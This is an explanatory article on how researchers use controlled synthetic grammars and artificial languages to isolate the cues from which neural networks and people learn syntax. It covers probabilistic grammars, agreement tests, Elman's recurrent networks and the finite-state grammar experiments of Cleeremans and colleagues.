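# Controlled synthetic grammars for isolating the statistical cues from which neural networks learn syntax

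## What a controlled synthetic grammar is and why researchers use one

A controlled synthetic grammar is a small set of rules that a researcher writes to generate training text for a neural network. Writing the rules lets the researcher know the text's statistics exactly and change them one at a time. The aim is to find out which cues let a network learn syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. A cue is an observable regularity in the words from which a learner could infer a syntactic rule or relation. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) traces the practice to the first generation of connectionist models, including Jeffrey Elman's simulations of around 1990.

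### Why ordinary text leaves the question open

Most of the networks in this research are language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, illustrates this with the sentence *the cat is on the mat*. After *cat*, the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next word, *is*, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that *is* will get a higher probability in similar contexts. The sentences used for these adjustments form the training set. Researchers hold back other sentences as a test set and measure how much probability the trained network assigns to the words in them.

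This procedure gives networks no explicit information about subjects or phrases, yet they learn a good deal of syntax from it. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of which concerns subject-verb agreement, the English rule that a verb takes a singular or plural form to match its subject. After *the keys to the cabinet*, a network that has learned the rule should prefer *are* to *is*, although the singular noun *cabinet* is closer to the verb. On a set of sentences like this, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 preferred the right form in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular subject. People produce the right form about 85% of the time.

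Many things besides grammar affect the probability a model gives a sentence. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* about 2⁻⁵⁵, about 64 times lower, because the second uses rarer words. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in what makes one of them ungrammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

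Passing still does not show which cues the model learned from, because they occur together in ordinary text. Linzen's examples show how easily a model can use one cue in place of another. The subject of an English verb is usually also the most recent noun, and in 95% of agreement cases in Wikipedia, no noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. A model could also use meaning to find the subject of *the dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark*, since parks do not bark. It can also rely on common word sequences instead of a grammatical rule. An early recurrent network correctly preferred *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* to *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?*, but a model that uses only the preceding word has the same preference, because *who is* is far more common in English than *who crying*.

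Careful test sentences remove part of the difficulty. Kristina Gulordava and her colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same category, producing strings such as *the ideas rowing in the lamp economy bark*. Accuracy fell, but less than it would have if the networks had relied on meaning alone. This test shows what a trained network can do without at test time, but not which cues taught it the rule, because the training text contained every cue at once. To find that out, a researcher has to control the training text.

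### A grammar with probabilities

Researchers usually use a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). It has a set of words, a set of abstract symbols such as "subject" or "prepositional phrase", a start symbol, and rules for rewriting each abstract symbol as a string of words, abstract symbols, or both. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for any one symbol add up to 1, as *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) sets out formally. "Context-free" means that the ways a symbol can be rewritten do not depend on the symbols around it.

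Six rules are enough for a fragment of English with agreement. In the table, x and y each stand for singular or plural, and x keeps the same value throughout a rule.

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| SENTENCE → SUBJECT(x) VERB(x) | 1/2 for x singular, 1/2 for x plural |
| SUBJECT(x) → *the* NOUN(x) | 3/4 |
| SUBJECT(x) → *the* NOUN(x) PHRASE | 1/4 |
| PHRASE → *near the* NOUN(y) | 1/2 for y singular, 1/2 for y plural |
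| NOUN → *dog* or *cat* if singular, *dogs* or *cats* if plural | 1/2 each |
| VERB → *barks* or *sleeps* if singular, *bark* or *sleep* if plural | 1/2 each |

To sample a sentence, a program begins with the start symbol and keeps rewriting symbols until only words remain, choosing among the rules for each symbol at random according to their probabilities. Suppose it chooses a plural sentence (1/2), a subject with a prepositional phrase (1/4), *dogs* (1/2), a singular noun inside the phrase (1/2), *cat* (1/2) and *bark* (1/2). The result is *the dogs near the cat bark*, and its probability is the product of these choices' probabilities, 1/128, or about 0.8%. The shorter *the dogs bark* has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/32, or about 9.4%. If a grammar can derive a string in several ways, the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those derivations.

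This grammar generates only 40 different sentences, so a corpus of any size repeats them, and a careless split would put the same sentence in both the training and the test set. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy: shuffle the distinct strings and assign them alternately to the two sets, keeping all copies of each string together. If a grammar's symbols can contain themselves, the rewriting may also run on too long. Chrupała and Alishahi, who generated bracketed arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)), controlled their size by dividing the chance of further nesting by a fixed factor at each level.

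A known grammar also fixes the ideal prediction at every point in a sentence. The probability of the next word is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far plus that word, divided by the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far. After *the dogs*, the ideal predictor gives 1/4 to *near* and 3/8 each to *bark* and *sleep*. After *the dogs near the cat*, it gives 1/2 each to *bark* and *sleep*, and zero to *barks* and *sleeps*. A predictor that used only the last word, *cat*, would instead give 35% to *barks* and 5% to *bark*, based on every place where *cat* can occur in this grammar. Researchers can therefore measure how far a network's predictions are from the ideal, and can often tell from its errors which shortcut it has taken.

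Language models of English are usually evaluated by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Lower is better, but nobody knows the lowest attainable value, because nobody knows the true distribution of English. *Transparency at the Source* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) estimated this minimum for a very large probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) instead. The study derived 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences taken from books, generated 7.5 million new sentences, and trained several kinds of network on them. The lowest possible perplexity was an estimated 183.1, based on a sample of 1,100 word predictions. A small GPT-2-type network reached 192.8, close to that minimum but measurably above it.

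In the same experiment, a network of the same type trained on the original book sentences reached a perplexity of 115.0, so real text contains a great deal of predictable structure that even 2.5 million rules had lost. Jumelet and Zuidema illustrate the cause by noting that a plain PCFG can encode that *dog* is a noun and *bark* a verb, but not that dogs bark more than cats do. In the six-rule grammar above, cats bark exactly as often as dogs. This unnatural evenness is useful when researchers want to isolate word order or number from meaning.

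### From a grammar to an experiment

An experiment begins with a syntactic rule and at least one rival that gives the same answers in most sentences. For agreement, Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, use "the verb agrees with its subject" and "the verb agrees with the closest preceding noun". The subject rule is hierarchical because it depends on sentence structure, while the nearest-noun rule is linear because it depends only on word order. The researcher then writes a grammar that produces the relevant sentences, generates several corpora that differ in one regularity, trains many networks on each corpus, and tests them on sentences for which the rules give different answers.

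The researcher can also control how often agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun require different verb forms. In the six-rule grammar, a quarter of subjects carry a prepositional phrase, and the noun in that phrase is equally likely to be singular or plural, whatever the subject is. The two nouns therefore differ in number in 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5% of sentences. In a corpus of 12,000 sentences, 1,500 on average would be direct evidence that the verb agrees with its subject and not the nearest noun. If the researcher changes one rule so that the noun in the phrase must match the subject in number, *the dogs near the cats bark* can still occur but *the dogs near the cat bark* cannot, and the proportion of informative sentences drops to zero. Intermediate proportions are just as easy to set. If the nouns differ in one phrase out of five, the proportion is 5%, about the rate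 at which Wikipedia sentences have a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number.

When the match holds, the corpus is ambiguous because both rules give the correct verb in every sentence. Both rules therefore fit the data equally well, but the network will still produce some output when it meets a new kind of sentence. Futrell and Mahowald stress that all learning is like this, since any finite body of data is compatible with many hypotheses. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among hypotheses that fit equally well. If networks of the same design learn different rules from two fully ambiguous corpora that differ in one other regularity, that difference is the likely cause. Hobbs and McCoy used this setup to study how predictable a verb's subject is.

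A disambiguating test shows which rule a network has learned by using sentences on which the candidate rules give different answers. These are usually minimal pairs, such as *the dogs near the cat bark* and *the dogs near the cat barks*. A network that follows the subject scores 100%, one that follows the nearest noun scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 50%. A score well below 50% therefore indicates that the network is following a specific wrong rule.

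A test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one can only distinguish between rules that its designer thought of. In *the dogs near the cat bark*, the subject is also the first noun, so a network that had learned "agree with the first noun" could also get a perfect score. Hobbs and McCoy avoided this problem by placing a phrase on each side of the subject. In *By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts*, agreeing with either the first noun or the noun nearest the verb gives the wrong verb form. A smaller problem is that the sentence meant to be ungrammatical may be grammatical on another reading. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, could check for this because they had the grammar that generated the language. They ran their "bad" sentences through it and found that some had a legitimate analysis.

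Networks of identical design, trained on the same kind of data, can also learn different rules. Sometimes a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, is enough to change which rule a network learns. Hobbs and McCoy did ten runs for every setting, each with new starting weights and a newly generated corpus, while Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld did three for each of their languages. Averaging across runs can hide differences between networks. A mean score of 50% could come from ten networks that guess, or from five that perfectly learned the subject rule and five that perfectly learned the nearest-noun rule. These two results would support opposite conclusions about what networks learn from the data.

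The hardest part is varying one regularity without changing others, because the statistics of a language are connected. In the six-rule grammar, a plural verb follows the word *cat* 10% of the time, but never once the nouns have to match in number. Requiring the match removes the direct evidence for the subject rule, but also makes the last noun a perfectly reliable guide to the verb. These two effects can't be separated, but in other cases a side effect can often be cancelled.

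Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a cancellation in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*. They wanted to know whether a network can treat a whole pattern of words as a unit and learn which words appear with it. Their language has two patterns, BAA and ABA, in which each letter stands for a class of 20 words. A word of class M accompanies the first pattern and a word of class N the second, with random filler words around them. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so counting which words occur together cannot distinguish M from N. But M and N never appeared together in the 320,000 strings built this way, which gave the network an unwanted cue. The team therefore added 480,000 strings, some containing both M and N, so that each class appeared in 40% of all strings and both appeared together in 16%, the rate expected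 if the two classes occurred independently (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The network separated the M words from the N words after about 39,200 training steps.

They then trained a second network on a control language in which every BAA had become ABA, which removed the cue of interest and kept everything else. This network never separated M from N, even though it trained fifteen times as long. The control matters more than the arithmetic because the added strings introduce another asymmetry: an M word sometimes shares a string with an N word but never with another M word. A network could in principle exploit this, but the control language has the same asymmetry, and it was not enough for the second network to separate M from N.

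A drawback of this control, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld observe, is that a researcher who writes a grammar usually also invents its word frequencies and its typical pairings of verbs with subjects and objects, which seldom resemble those in real language. Altering real text keeps natural frequencies but mostly limits the researcher to structures that the text already contains. As a compromise, they extract the meanings of English sentences and express the same meanings through 96 different written grammars.

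### Whether a cue is present, sufficient or used

Researchers may draw three conclusions from experiments of this kind, and each needs different evidence. The first is that a cue is present in the learner's data, which they can establish by counting. The second is that the cue is sufficient, meaning that a learner with no other evidence for the rule still learns it. Training a learner on ambiguous data and then giving it a disambiguating test can show this. The third is that learners use the cue even when they have other cues and might succeed without it. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) examine all three for words like *the* and *of* in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, using counts from 186 languages, altered training text and tests on trained models.

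*Who is* occurs frequently in English, and that frequency is sufficient for choosing the right question in the test about the crying boy, since a model with no other information succeeds. Neither fact establishes that the recurrent network relied on the cue. Similarly, a network's success on a synthetic grammar shows that the cue can be sufficient for that kind of learner, but not whether English contains the cue in the required strength. Hobbs and McCoy write that simulations like theirs can show which learning strategies could be effective, "not whether children actually use those strategies."

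Evidence that a cue is sufficient for learning syntax is still useful because it bears on arguments that some piece of syntax is unlearnable without innate knowledge of grammar. A network that lacks such knowledge but learns that piece of syntax from word strings is a counterexample. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) gives this as a main reason for linguists to care about what networks can learn. The strength of the counterexample depends on how closely the training data resemble what a child hears.

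### Artificial languages for people

Psychologists were already using the method on human learners in the 1960s, when Martin Braine and Arthur Reber, among others, exposed people to strings from miniature artificial grammars and tested what they had learned. Early results on syntax were discouraging. Adults in a 1969 study learned where each word could appear in a two-word string, but not which classes of words went together. In later experiments, learners could acquire more complex grammars if extra cues such as pictures, intonation or function words marked the phrases.

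The idea that word statistics might mark phrases came from work on infants. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported that eight-month-olds could pick out word-like units from two minutes of continuous artificial speech. They proposed that infants use transitional probability, the chance of one element given the one before it, which is high inside a word and drops at its edge. Saffran (2001), in *The Use of Predictive Dependencies in Language Learning*, extended the approach to phrases. She noted that *the* almost guarantees a later noun, but a noun can occur without *the*, and she built a language in which such one-way dependencies were the only cue to phrase structure. Adults and children learned its basics. She also stated that a statistical account requires the information to be in the input and learners to be able to detect it.

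Thompson and Newport (2007), in *Statistical Learning of Syntax*, reexamined several of the earlier languages and found that transitional probability was no higher inside phrases than between them, which may be why those learners needed pictures or intonation. For their own first experiment, they designed a language in which it was higher inside phrases. The basic sentence had six word classes in a fixed order, ABCDEF, with three nonsense words in each class, and the phrases were AB, CD and EF. Half of the 96 sentences that participants heard had all three phrases, and each of the others left one phrase out. An A word was therefore always followed by a B word, but only 64 of the 80 sentences with a B word continued with a C word, so the transitional probability was 1.00 inside the phrase and 0.80 at its edge. In the control language, any adjacent pair of classes could be missing, which made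 every transitional probability 0.90 while leaving 72 of the 96 sentences the same.

Thirty-two students listened for 20 minutes on each of five days. When asked which of two word pairs sounded more like a unit, those who had heard the dips chose the phrases more often than the control group did, on both the first day (p = .004) and the last (p = .0018). They were also better at recognising correct new sentences, by a smaller margin. The control group also chose the phrases more often than chance, so something besides the dips favoured those pairs, and the evidence for the cue is the difference between the groups. In a later experiment, participants learned best from a language that combined optional, repeated and moved phrases with word classes of different sizes. It was the most complex language of the set, and its dips were deeper, down to 0.52.

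These students already spoke English, a language full of optional and movable phrases, and a hundred minutes of nonsense words cannot undo that experience. Researchers also cannot control what a child hears for years. A network starts from random weights and learns only from the sentences its trainers give it. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls this kind of training controlled rearing, after experiments in which researchers raise newborn chicks among objects that move only slowly or only fast, to learn what visual experience chicks need to recognise an object.

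## Elman's recurrent networks and the small grammar they learned

A network that predicts the next word needs memory of earlier words. After *the dogs near the cat*, the last word alone would suggest a singular verb. Some modellers in the 1980s presented a whole sequence at once, with a separate set of input units for each position. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, objected that this limits the length of a sequence, and that the same pattern becomes an entirely different input if it starts two positions later. His network read one word at a time and received its previous internal state as an extra input. He adapted the idea from Michael Jordan, whose 1986 network fed back its previous output instead.

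### The simple recurrent network

The simple recurrent network (SRN) has input units, context units, hidden units and output units, each holding a number between 0 and 1. It handles every word in five steps:

1. The program sets the input units to the code for the current word. The context units hold a copy of the hidden units' values from the previous word, or 0.5 each if there was no previous word.
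2. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the input and context values and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Each output unit does the same with the hidden values. Every word has its own output unit, and a higher value is a stronger prediction that this word comes next.
4. The program compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the weights by backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to the error.
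5. The program copies the hidden values into the context units, one for one, over connections that training never changes.

In symbols, with x(t) for the code of word t, h(t) for the hidden values and y(t) for the output, and leaving out constant terms:

h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t−1))

y(t) = σ(V h(t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training adjusts the weights in W, U and V. Since h(t−1) depends on the previous word and on h(t−2), the network can retain information about a word for many steps.

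The training method limits how the networks learn syntax. In the very similar networks of *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (Rohde and Plaut, 1997), the program traced each error back only through the current step. If such a network gets a verb's number wrong, the correction can improve how it uses any trace of the subject left in the context units, but cannot strengthen that trace at the earlier step when the network read the subject.

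### Word classes from word order alone

For his first simulation with sentences, Elman wrote a program that filled templates such as human–eat–food from a list of 29 nouns and verbs. It produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*. He joined them into one stream of more than 27,000 words, with no markers between sentences.

Elman coded each word as 30 zeros and a single 1, whose position he assigned at random. The codes for *cat* and *dog* therefore differ exactly as much as those for *cat* and *smash*. If all the nouns had shared a digit, the network could have treated them alike from the start, and finding them grouped together would have revealed little about learning. With arbitrary codes, the network could learn a word's class only from its distribution, meaning the words that come before and after it.

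The network had 150 hidden units and went through the stream six times. Elman compared its output with the ideal prediction at each point, which he estimated by counting which words came next in all the sentences of the corpus that began the same way. The mean cosine between the output and this estimate was 0.916, where 1 means the two are proportional and 0 means they have no word in common.

Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and averaged the hidden-layer values for each word. A clustering program arranged the 29 averages in a tree by similarity. The main division was between verbs and nouns. The verbs split into those that always, sometimes or never take an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with smaller groups for humans, large animals, small animals, food and breakable things. All these groups reflect the templates, in which, for example,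 only lions, dragons and monsters eat people. The network had recovered many of the grammar's unlabelled word classes from word order.

Elman reports an objection from Tony Plate that averaging over contexts could give words of the same class similar hidden values even in a network that had learned nothing. The hidden values depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words. In reply, Elman clustered every occurrence of every word separately and found none in another word's branch. That rules out an error in grouping occurrences by word, but words of the same class still have similar contexts, so testing the larger groups requires a comparison with an untrained network. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) mentions such a comparison for a later network, whose hidden states had no discernible structure before training.

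He then replaced *man* with *zog*, a code the network had never received, without further training. *Zog* took the place of *man* in the tree. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, and the *zog* input unit had been inactive throughout training, so its weights still had their random starting values. The information that placed *zog* among the humans must therefore have come from the context units. This is a limited kind of generalisation, and researchers later disputed whether such networks can handle new combinations of familiar words.

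### Prediction as a source of negative evidence

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, gives several reasons for using prediction as the task. The next word is observable, so nobody has to supply grammatical labels that a child would never receive. Human listeners also predict, and unexpected words produce distinctive electrical activity in their brains. To predict well, a network must discover the regularities behind word order.

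His other reason concerns Baker's paradox. Children often form grammatical rules that are too general, and it is unclear how they give them up, since they apparently receive no corrections or ignore the ones they get. Elman suggests that if children silently predict what they are about to hear, their failed predictions are indirect negative evidence.

Suppose a network has learned from *girls feed dogs* that verbs take objects, and so predicts a noun after *girls live*. Each time the sentence ends there instead, the correction lowers the outputs for nouns and raises the output for the full stop. The network gradually stops predicting a noun after *girls live*, although nobody has marked *girls live dogs* as wrong.

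Rohde (2004), in *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks*, calls this implicit negative evidence. He reserves "indirect" for what children learn from how other people react to what they say, such as by misunderstanding them. He adds that implicit evidence works only if sentences occur with reasonably stable probabilities. In E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of learning, a grammatical structure may be missing from the input for any finite time, so a learner can conclude nothing from its absence. A corpus sampled from a probabilistic grammar meets Rohde's condition, but a continuation that has not yet occurred may still be rare rather than ungrammatical.

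Prediction errors can also mark the boundaries of units. In another of the 1990 simulations, Elman gave a network 200 sentences as an unbroken stream of 4,963 letters. Its errors were large at the first letter of a word and usually shrank as the word went on. Saffran, Aslin and Newport later proposed that infants use a similar pattern, in transitional probabilities, to find word boundaries.

### A grammar with clauses inside clauses

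The 1990 sentences were too short to contain one clause inside another. Elman's 1991 grammar removed that limit:

| Symbol | What it can become |
|---|---|
| Sentence | noun phrase + verb phrase + full stop |
| Noun phrase | a name, a noun, or a noun + relative clause |
| Verb phrase | a verb, with or without a noun phrase after it |
| Relative clause | *who* + verb phrase, or *who* + noun phrase + verb phrase |
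| Noun | *boy, girl, cat, dog, boys, girls, cats, dogs* |
| Name | *John, Mary* |
| Verb | *chase, feed, see, hear, walk, live*, and the same six with *-s* |

Elman gives the vocabulary as 23 items, but the 8 nouns, 12 verbs, *who* and full stop he lists add up to 22. Including the two names makes ten nouns and 24 items, and Rohde and Plaut also count ten nouns in his grammar.

The grammar also requires each verb to agree in number with its own subject. *Chase* and *feed* require an object, *see* and *hear* allow one, and *walk* and *live* cannot take one. As before, the word codes are arbitrary, so the network starts with no indication that *boy* is more closely related to *boys* than to *chase*. It has to learn which words are nouns, which nouns are plural and which noun in a sentence is the subject.

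Relative clauses make this harder. In *dog who boys feed sees girl*, the verb *sees* must agree with *dog*, even though the plural noun *boys* and the plural verb *feed* come between them. *Feed* requires an object but has none after it, because *dog* already fills that role. The grammar is also recursive, since a noun inside a relative clause can have its own relative clause. This allows centre embeddings such as *boys who girls who dogs chase see hear*, in which the dogs chase the girls, the girls see the boys and the boys hear.

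Elman trained a network with 70 units in its main hidden layer on four successive corpora of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each. Sentences with a relative clause made up 0% of the first corpus, then 25%, 50% and 75% of the later ones. The average sentence length rose from about 3.5 to 6.0 items, counting the full stop. On new sentences generated with the same mix as the fourth corpus, the mean cosine between the network's output and the observed next-word frequencies was 0.852.

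This figure is weaker evidence that the network learned grammar than it may appear. Where the six plural verbs are equally likely, a network that ignored number and spread its prediction evenly over all twelve verbs would still score 0.71. The rules also allow only 440 different simple sentences, and the first corpus alone contained 10,000 sentences drawn from that set. Simple sentences made up a quarter of the test set, and most of them must have already appeared in training.

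The individual predictions are more informative. After *boys who Mary chases*, the network predicted a verb that agrees with *boys*, although *Mary* is closer. It did not predict a noun, although one always follows *chases* in simple sentences. After *boys who Mary*, it had already favoured verbs that require an object, since *boys* had to be the object of the next verb. Elman describes these examples as representative, but he does not report error rates by sentence type.

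The examples also don't rule out that the network makes each main verb agree with the first noun, which in this grammar is always the subject of the main clause. This rule would get every main verb right, but the network would need something more for the verbs in relative clauses, such as *chases* in the example above, which agrees with the second noun.

### Reading clause structure from the hidden states

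To find out how the network managed this, Elman examined its hidden states. Each state is a list of 70 numbers, or a point in 70-dimensional space, and the information about grammatical number or clause structure may be spread over many units. He used principal component analysis, which replaces the original axes with new ones. The first new axis follows the direction in which the points vary most, and each later axis follows the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

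To find the new axes, the program freezes the weights and records the hidden state h after every word in the training set. It then computes the covariance matrix C of these states, which measures how strongly each pair of units varies together. The axes are the vectors v that satisfy Cv = λv, in order of λ, the variance along each axis. The position of a state on an axis is v · (h − m), where m is the mean state. Plotting these positions word by word shows the path that the network follows through a sentence.

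On the second axis, the paths for *boy who boys chase chases boy* and *boys who boys chase chase boy* separated at the first noun and stayed apart through the relative clause, which is identical in the two sentences. They converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number has no effect on what can follow. The network therefore kept this information for about as long as the task required.

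Elman found that the first and third axes showed the type of verb, and the first and eleventh showed the depth of a clause. When plotted on the first and eleventh axes, a relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause but was shifted to one side, and a clause inside it was shifted again. He took this as evidence that the network represented the clauses as parts of a larger structure. The pattern deteriorated after about three levels of embedding. This affected centre-embedded sentences, which require the network to return to earlier subjects, more than sentences like *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, which do not.

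The plots show that an observer can recover clause depth from the hidden states. Elman did not change a state along the plotted direction and observe the effect, so the plots do not establish that the network's predictions depend on that direction. This matters because the two relative clauses in *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy* followed distinguishable paths, although the prediction task does not require any distinction between them. The number plot is better evidence that predictions depend on the plotted difference, because that difference lasts exactly as long as it is useful for the task.

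### Starting small

Elman chose the order of the four corpora after a network trained on the full language from the outset failed to master even the training sentences. Oddly, that network sometimes made the main verb agree with its subject across several relative clauses, but got agreement wrong between a neighbouring subject and verb, as in *the boys who the girl chase see the dog*.

His 1993 study compares this failure with two gradual procedures. In one, the sentences became more complex over five phases:

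| Phase | Simple sentences | Complex sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 |

The network made five passes through each corpus and then performed well, with a mean cosine of 0.852. (Elman's 1991 account describes only the first four phases but gives the same final figures.) Elman reports that both the failure and the success recurred with other starting weights, network designs and learning settings.

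Elman acknowledges that children do not hear only simple sentences at first, but their memory does grow. So in the other procedure, he used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory. During the first phase, the program reset all the context units to 0.5 after every third or fourth word. It then extended the interval to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally stopped resetting them. The first phase needed twelve passes instead of five, but the network eventually performed as well as the one that started with simple sentences.

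Elman argues that a short memory helps by filtering the input. A network that can connect only three or four words learns mostly from simple sentences and short fragments, where embedding doesn't obscure word class, number and verb type. Learning these distinctions early narrows the search for a solution once the network can learn from longer sentences. A network that receives everything at once can settle on a solution that works fairly often but is wrong.

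Part of the argument rests on how backpropagation adjusts weights. It changes the weight from unit j to unit i by Δw = η · δ · a, where η is a small constant, a is the activity of unit j, and δ is the error at unit i multiplied by the slope of the squashing function σ. The slope is 0.25 when unit i's activity is 0.5 but about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the same error produces a change about 25 times smaller when the unit is near the limit of its range. As weights grow during training, more units approach their limits, and early mistakes become hard to undo.

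The same argument implies that starting small can do harm. Elman gives the example of exclusive-or, a function whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If training withholds the case with two 1s until late, the network typically learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three cases, and cannot recover. A restricted start helps only if the restricted data suggest the right rule. Elman nevertheless proposed that young children's limited memory may help them learn language, in line with Elissa Newport's "less is more" hypothesis. Rohde and Plaut later failed to reproduce the advantage of starting small.

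### Many cues in one grammar

Elman's results show that word order, without meaning or labels, can be enough for an SRN to learn a good deal about agreement across a relative clause. They do not show which features of the word order were responsible. Sentences such as *dog who boys feed sees girl* are one candidate, since they contradict the nearest-noun rule and so made the training corpora unambiguous. Other candidates are the many simple sentences in which the subject stands next to its verb, and the word *who* at the start of every relative clause.

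The staged corpora cannot separate them either. The second corpus added *who*, longer sentences, subjects at a distance from their verbs, and verbs without their usual objects, all at once. The limited-memory experiment kept the language constant and changed only how much of it the network could connect. To measure how much the conflicting nouns contributed, for instance, Elman would have needed a second language with as many relative clauses, in which every noun between a subject and its verb matched the subject in number.

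The grammar also left out semantic cues. Rohde and Plaut describe it as essentially purely syntactic because all the words in a class behave alike, as cats and dogs do in the six-rule grammar. They kept almost the same rules but added restrictions on who can do what to whom, and they varied in steps how often those restrictions applied between a noun and its relative clause.

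## How a weak statistical link across a clause changes what a recurrent network learns

In *the dogs that chased the cat are playful*, a network has to retain the number of *dogs* across four words to predict the verb's form. The words in between can make this easier or harder. If a pack of dogs and a single dog tend to chase different things, the subject's number also helps to predict the words inside the clause, so training on those words favours retaining it. Two research teams, one using strings of letters and the other a grammar very close to Elman's, varied the strength of this link without changing the long-distance rule.

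### A last letter that depends on the first

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's simple recurrent network (SRN) on a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points and arrows with a letter on each arrow. A program produces a string by following arrows from the start to the end and writing down their letters. The diagram came from Reber's experiments with people. Each of its five letters appears on two arrows. After TX the next letter is S or X, but after TXX it is T or V, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one correctly.

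A network with only three hidden units learned this grammar after training on 60,000 strings. Given 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, it accepted all the grammatical ones and rejected the rest. A larger network could use small differences in how a string had begun. In a version of the language that allowed at most eight letters, it correctly predicted V or P after TSSXXV, but only V after the longer TSSSXXV.

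The team then built a grammar with a long-distance rule. A string that began with T had to end with T, and one that began with P had to end with P. The letters in between came from the same smaller grammar in both cases. At first, each choice in this embedded part had a probability of 0.5, whatever the first letter was. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both possible last letters equally, regardless of how the string had begun.

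In the second version, only the probabilities changed. After T, the embedded part was somewhat more likely to follow the upper arrows in the diagram, and after P the lower ones. With the same amount of training, a new network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of strings and wrongly in 11.3%. In the other 21.8%, neither letter received more than 60% of the total output. Accuracy was very high when the embedded part was short, and fell to chance when it was seven letters long.

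In the biased language, the embedded letters are evidence about the first letter, so a network that retained nothing of the first letter could still predict T when the string had followed the upper arrows. Cleeremans and colleagues ruled out this explanation by testing the network on strings from the unbiased version, in which the embedded letters carry no information about the first one. The network's correct predictions must therefore have come from a trace of the first letter in its hidden state.

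### Why the trace fades or survives

A slight bias can matter so much because the network's expected squared error is lowest when its output for a letter equals the probability that the letter comes next. If that probability is p and the output is a, the expected squared error is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², which is (a − p)² more than its minimum at a = p.

Suppose X comes next with probability 0.6 if the string began with T, and 0.4 if it began with P. A network that has not retained the first letter can do no better than output 0.5, which adds (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01 to its expected squared error. If both probabilities are 0.5, losing the first letter adds no error. At the end of the string, where the first letter determines the last, losing the first letter adds 0.25.

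The large error comes too late to help much, because the training program cannot trace it back to the steps where the network read the earlier letters. The small error inside the embedded part arises while the hidden state still holds information about the first letter. Each correction makes the hidden state keep that information for one more prediction, and the program then copies the hidden state into the context units for the next step.

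Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, showed that training without such a bias can erase the trace of an earlier letter. They considered the strings PSSSP and TSSST. Even an untrained network has slightly different hidden states for the two, because the different first letters leave different values in its context units. But the correct predictions are identical until the last letter, and hidden states that lead to the same predictions tend to become alike during training. As the network gets better at predicting the shared letters, it can therefore lose the difference it needs to predict the last one, and its total error may rise again.

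More hidden units slow this loss. When the researchers fed untrained networks the same letter repeatedly, those with three hidden units settled into a constant state after about three letters, and those with 15 did so after about eight. They also trained networks of four sizes, from 7 to 120 hidden units, on strings with 2 to 12 shared letters. Larger networks learned faster, especially on long strings, but at every size training time grew exponentially with the number of shared letters.

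The 1991 study also repeated the experiment with the embedded grammar and got a different result for the unbiased version:

| Experiment | Embedded part | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleeremans and colleagues | unbiased | no preference between T and P | – | – |
| Cleeremans and colleagues | biased | 66.9% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | unbiased | 75% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
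| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | biased | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The later network trained on 900,000 unbiased strings averaging 6.5 letters, or almost 5.9 million letters in total, more than twice as many as in 1989. The researchers had also removed two loops from the embedded grammar to keep its strings short. Under these easier conditions, a network could learn the rule from unbiased strings most of the time. The bias therefore helps but is not required, and the complete failure in 1989 was partly due to longer strings and less training. The papers describe one network for each condition, so they do not show how much the percentages vary with the random seed.

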